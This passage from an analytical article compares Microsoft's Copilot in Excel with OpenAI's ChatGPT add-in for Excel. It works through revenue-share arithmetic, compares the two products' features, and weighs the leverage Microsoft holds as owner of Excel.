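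The analysts Foley quoted saw the deal as a sign that both companies wanted to rely on each other less. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and pointed to its work with Anthropic, "which arguably is the industry leader now". Wes Miller thought the change might help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

### What Microsoft earns from 1,000 seats

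Suppose a firm buys 1,000 ChatGPT seats at $25 a month. OpenAI takes in $25,000 and, at 20%, owes Microsoft $5,000.

The calculation below uses a Copilot price of $30 per user a month, Microsoft's launch price for large companies in 2023. Firms may pay a different price now, especially if they buy Copilot as part of a bundle.

| Monthly amounts | 1,000 ChatGPT seats | 1,000 Copilot seats |
|---|---|---|
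| The firm pays | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Microsoft takes in | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| OpenAI takes in, after the revenue share | $20,000 | $0 |

Microsoft takes in six times as much from the Copilot seats, and would still take in three times as much if the firm paid only $15 for Copilot.

These figures are revenues before costs. Microsoft earns the $5,000 at almost no cost, but with Copilot it has to pay for the computing behind every request, and perhaps for Anthropic's models as well. If those costs used up half the price, Microsoft would keep $15,000 from Copilot, three times its share of the ChatGPT sale.

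The table also leaves out Azure. If OpenAI spent another $5,000 a month running the 1,000 ChatGPT seats on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft's monthly revenue from them would rise to $10,000, though it would have to supply the computing. The two companies' results suggest OpenAI's Azure payments are large. If OpenAI owed 20% on all of its $10 billion in third-quarter revenue, that would account for $2 billion of what Microsoft received from it. Most of the other $8 billion Microsoft received from OpenAI was probably for Azure. That includes the cost of training new models, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of one spreadsheet user.

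Whether Microsoft gains or loses depends on how many of the ChatGPT buyers would otherwise have paid for Copilot. With L as the number of Copilot seats it loses for every 1,000 ChatGPT seats sold, and ignoring Azure, Microsoft's monthly revenue changes by:

$5,000 − $30 × L

| Copilot seats lost | Change in Microsoft's monthly revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$5,000 |
| 100 | +$2,000 |
| 167 | about $0 |
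| 300 | −$4,000 |
| 1,000 | −$25,000 |

Microsoft is worse off if more than about one in six ChatGPT seats replaces a Copilot seat. If Copilot's running costs are half its price, the break-even point rises to one in three. Once OpenAI has reached the cap, Microsoft no longer receives a revenue share to offset lost Copilot seats.

### How Copilot compares with the add-in

Microsoft has spent much of 2026 making Copilot more useful to finance teams. *Microsoft Copilot can now handle more of your finance work in Excel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in June it added reusable skills, connectors to financial data and features for tracing where results come from. The update also included a planning mode, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle les fonctions IA d'Excel*. OpenAI had added skills and connectors to its own panel two months before the update. *Microsoft is fuelling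 up Excel with lots more AI tools* (Hale, 2026) quotes the pitch that plenty of AI tools claim to be built for finance, but Copilot was "proving it in practice". This sales claim should get the same scepticism as OpenAI's.

By the end of October, Microsoft was promoting more than 25 new finance skills and plugins from partners, according to *Microsoft Touts New Accounting Capabilities for Copilot* (Bramwell, 2026). Some of the plugins are for capital markets and work in Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) then included the accounting skills. They can reconcile accounts, which means explaining why two records of the same money differ. Suppose a company's bank statement shows $52,000 and its own books show $50,500 because a supplier hasn't yet cashed a $1,500 cheque. Copilot is meant to match the transactions, find the cheque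 and list it for an accountant to review. It can also draft journal entries, check that they balance, and explain why results differ from the plan.

These skills are only available through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, so many firms won't have them yet.

| | Copilot in Excel | ChatGPT for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Excel's features | Part of Excel, with its own buttons and change log | Works through the interface for add-ins, and macros may not work fully |
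| Models | OpenAI's, plus Anthropic's through early access | OpenAI's |
| Data connections | Financial data providers and the firm's own files | Financial data providers and the firm's own systems |
| Price | $30 a month when introduced in 2023, with usage charges for some models | Limited free version, then ChatGPT plan limits or credits |

Copilot's clearest advantage is that Microsoft can put it anywhere in Excel. When a cell shows an error such as #REF!, a user on Windows can now hover over it, read an explanation and select "Fix this error" to have Copilot repair the formula. A ChatGPT user has to open the panel and describe the problem. Copilot can also answer questions about read-only workbooks and keep working on an iPhone after the user switches to another app.

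Two features that Microsoft is still testing could matter more to analysts. One lets Copilot group the data in a pivot table, for instance by turning daily sales into monthly totals. Dogra's guide in May listed pivot tables among the things OpenAI's add-in couldn't handle. The other feature gathers Copilot's edits into summary cards in Excel's list of changes. Reviewers need something like this because an agent can change hundreds of cells at once.

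Microsoft can drop even features built into Excel. For about a year, it tested COPILOT(), a function that let users write plain-language requests inside a formula. It dropped the function in August without fully releasing it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*. A firm that had used the function in its workbooks during the test would have had to replace those formulas.

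Copilot's choice of models is a more surprising advantage. Since November, its users have been able to pick GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models. Through the early-access programme they can also use GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, if an administrator has turned on usage-based billing and set aside credits. The newest model that outside testers have reported in OpenAI's panel is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Poeltl and colleagues found in their October test. OpenAI may have updated the panel since, but Microsoft currently makes it clearer to customers which model is working on a financial forecast.

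The two products are becoming more alike in their use of data. Microsoft's *Use connected financial intelligence with Copilot in real financial workflows* (2026) gives the example of a team preparing for a client review, which needs both the latest market data and what the firm already knows about the client. A firm that keeps its documents with Microsoft may find it easier to use its client information with Copilot, since it doesn't have to give another company access to those documents.

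Individuals can try ChatGPT in Excel for free. A firm that already pays for ChatGPT may prefer to use that subscription before buying another, while a company that already has Copilot in a bundle has an incentive to use Copilot first.

It is still unclear whether ChatGPT or Copilot makes fewer mistakes. Copilot struggled in Kenji Farré's trial in April, but Microsoft has since changed Copilot's models and skills. Both products can now run on similar OpenAI models, so differences between them will come largely from the software around the models.

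### Does the add-in take customers from Copilot?

There is a good case that the add-in competes with Microsoft's Copilot. Both products work inside the Excel window and do many of the same jobs, so a finance department has little reason to pay for both. The add-in also weakens one of Copilot's main selling points, that it works where people already have their files open. Before March, someone who preferred ChatGPT had to move data back and forth between Excel and a browser.

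The free version can also hurt Microsoft. If a shop owner uses it twice a month instead of paying for Copilot, Microsoft gets no share of a ChatGPT subscription because the owner doesn't have one.

The add-in might also make it easier to leave Excel in the long run. Copilot is built into Microsoft's programs, whereas ChatGPT also works in Google Sheets. A small firm that has trained its staff to use ChatGPT and saved its house style as a skill would have less to relearn if it moved to Sheets.

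The other view is that the add-in helps Microsoft by keeping people in Excel. A bank that buys the add-in keeps its Office licences. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI's payments for Azure, and it gains 27% of any increase in OpenAI's value.

This reading is strongest for firms that would never have bought Copilot. If they add ChatGPT to Excel, Microsoft gets some revenue from an AI product that it didn't have to sell or support.

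Microsoft would be taking a considerable risk if it damaged OpenAI, one of its large customers, to protect some Copilot sales. At $30 a month each, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter, compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft took in from OpenAI between July and September. Filings suggest that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

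But Microsoft would still receive most of the $10 billion without the add-in, because OpenAI needs Azure for everything else it does. A fair comparison would be between the revenue the add-in brings Microsoft and the Copilot sales it displaces, but neither company publishes those figures. Copilot is still selling, with 30 million seats, but it is unclear how many more Microsoft would have sold without competition inside Excel.

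For large companies, the first reading seems more convincing. They are the most likely to be choosing between the two products, and one lost Copilot seat in six is enough to wipe out Microsoft's gain. For individuals and small firms, the second probably holds more often, since many of them wouldn't have paid for Copilot anyway. Microsoft can also limit its losses by offering OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inside Copilot, so that a firm that wants Claude or a new GPT model in Excel can get it without leaving Microsoft's product.

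### What Microsoft could do as the owner of Excel

OpenAI needs Microsoft's cooperation to keep the add-in working. Microsoft could remove it from the store, delay its updates or tighten the rules for AI add-ins. It could also change the interface through which ChatGPT reads and edits cells. The terms the companies published in April cover cloud services, licences and payments, and OpenAI has not pointed to any promise about Excel or the store.

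Microsoft can favour Copilot by keeping the best places in Excel for it. The "Fix this error" button already opens Copilot, and the grouped list of changes covers Copilot's edits. If Microsoft never gives other companies' add-ins the same access, ChatGPT will remain a separate panel at the side of the screen. Microsoft could also include Copilot in more Office subscriptions, which would make ChatGPT look like an extra expense.

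Microsoft is unlikely to take harsher measures, for several reasons. Banks and software companies have built their own tools on the same interface, so a change meant to hinder ChatGPT could break many of those too. An outright ban would attract the attention of the regulators Miller had in mind. It would also hurt OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake, and annoy firms that want to choose their own AI supplier.

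OpenAI's cloud contracts give it some leverage over Microsoft. At the end of 2025, customers had ordered $625 billion of cloud services that Microsoft had yet to deliver, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of that (about $281 billion), according to Foley. OpenAI can't easily get out of those commitments, but after April it can take new business to Amazon or Google.

Microsoft has shown no public sign of treating rival add-ins worse since March. ChatGPT has expanded from Excel to PowerPoint and Word, and SpaceXAI brought Grok to Excel in July. This autumn, Office updates erased some Claude users' chat history and skills. The losses show how exposed an add-in is to Microsoft's changes, but they look like the result of a technical fault. Microsoft sells Claude models through Copilot and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the quarter to June, so it had little reason to sabotage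 Claude's add-in.

OpenAI has made itself somewhat less dependent on Microsoft by supporting Google Sheets and by letting ChatGPT Work create spreadsheet files without opening Excel. Neither is much help to an analyst whose bank keeps thousands of linked workbooks in Excel, so OpenAI will need Microsoft's permission for some time to serve its most valuable finance customers.
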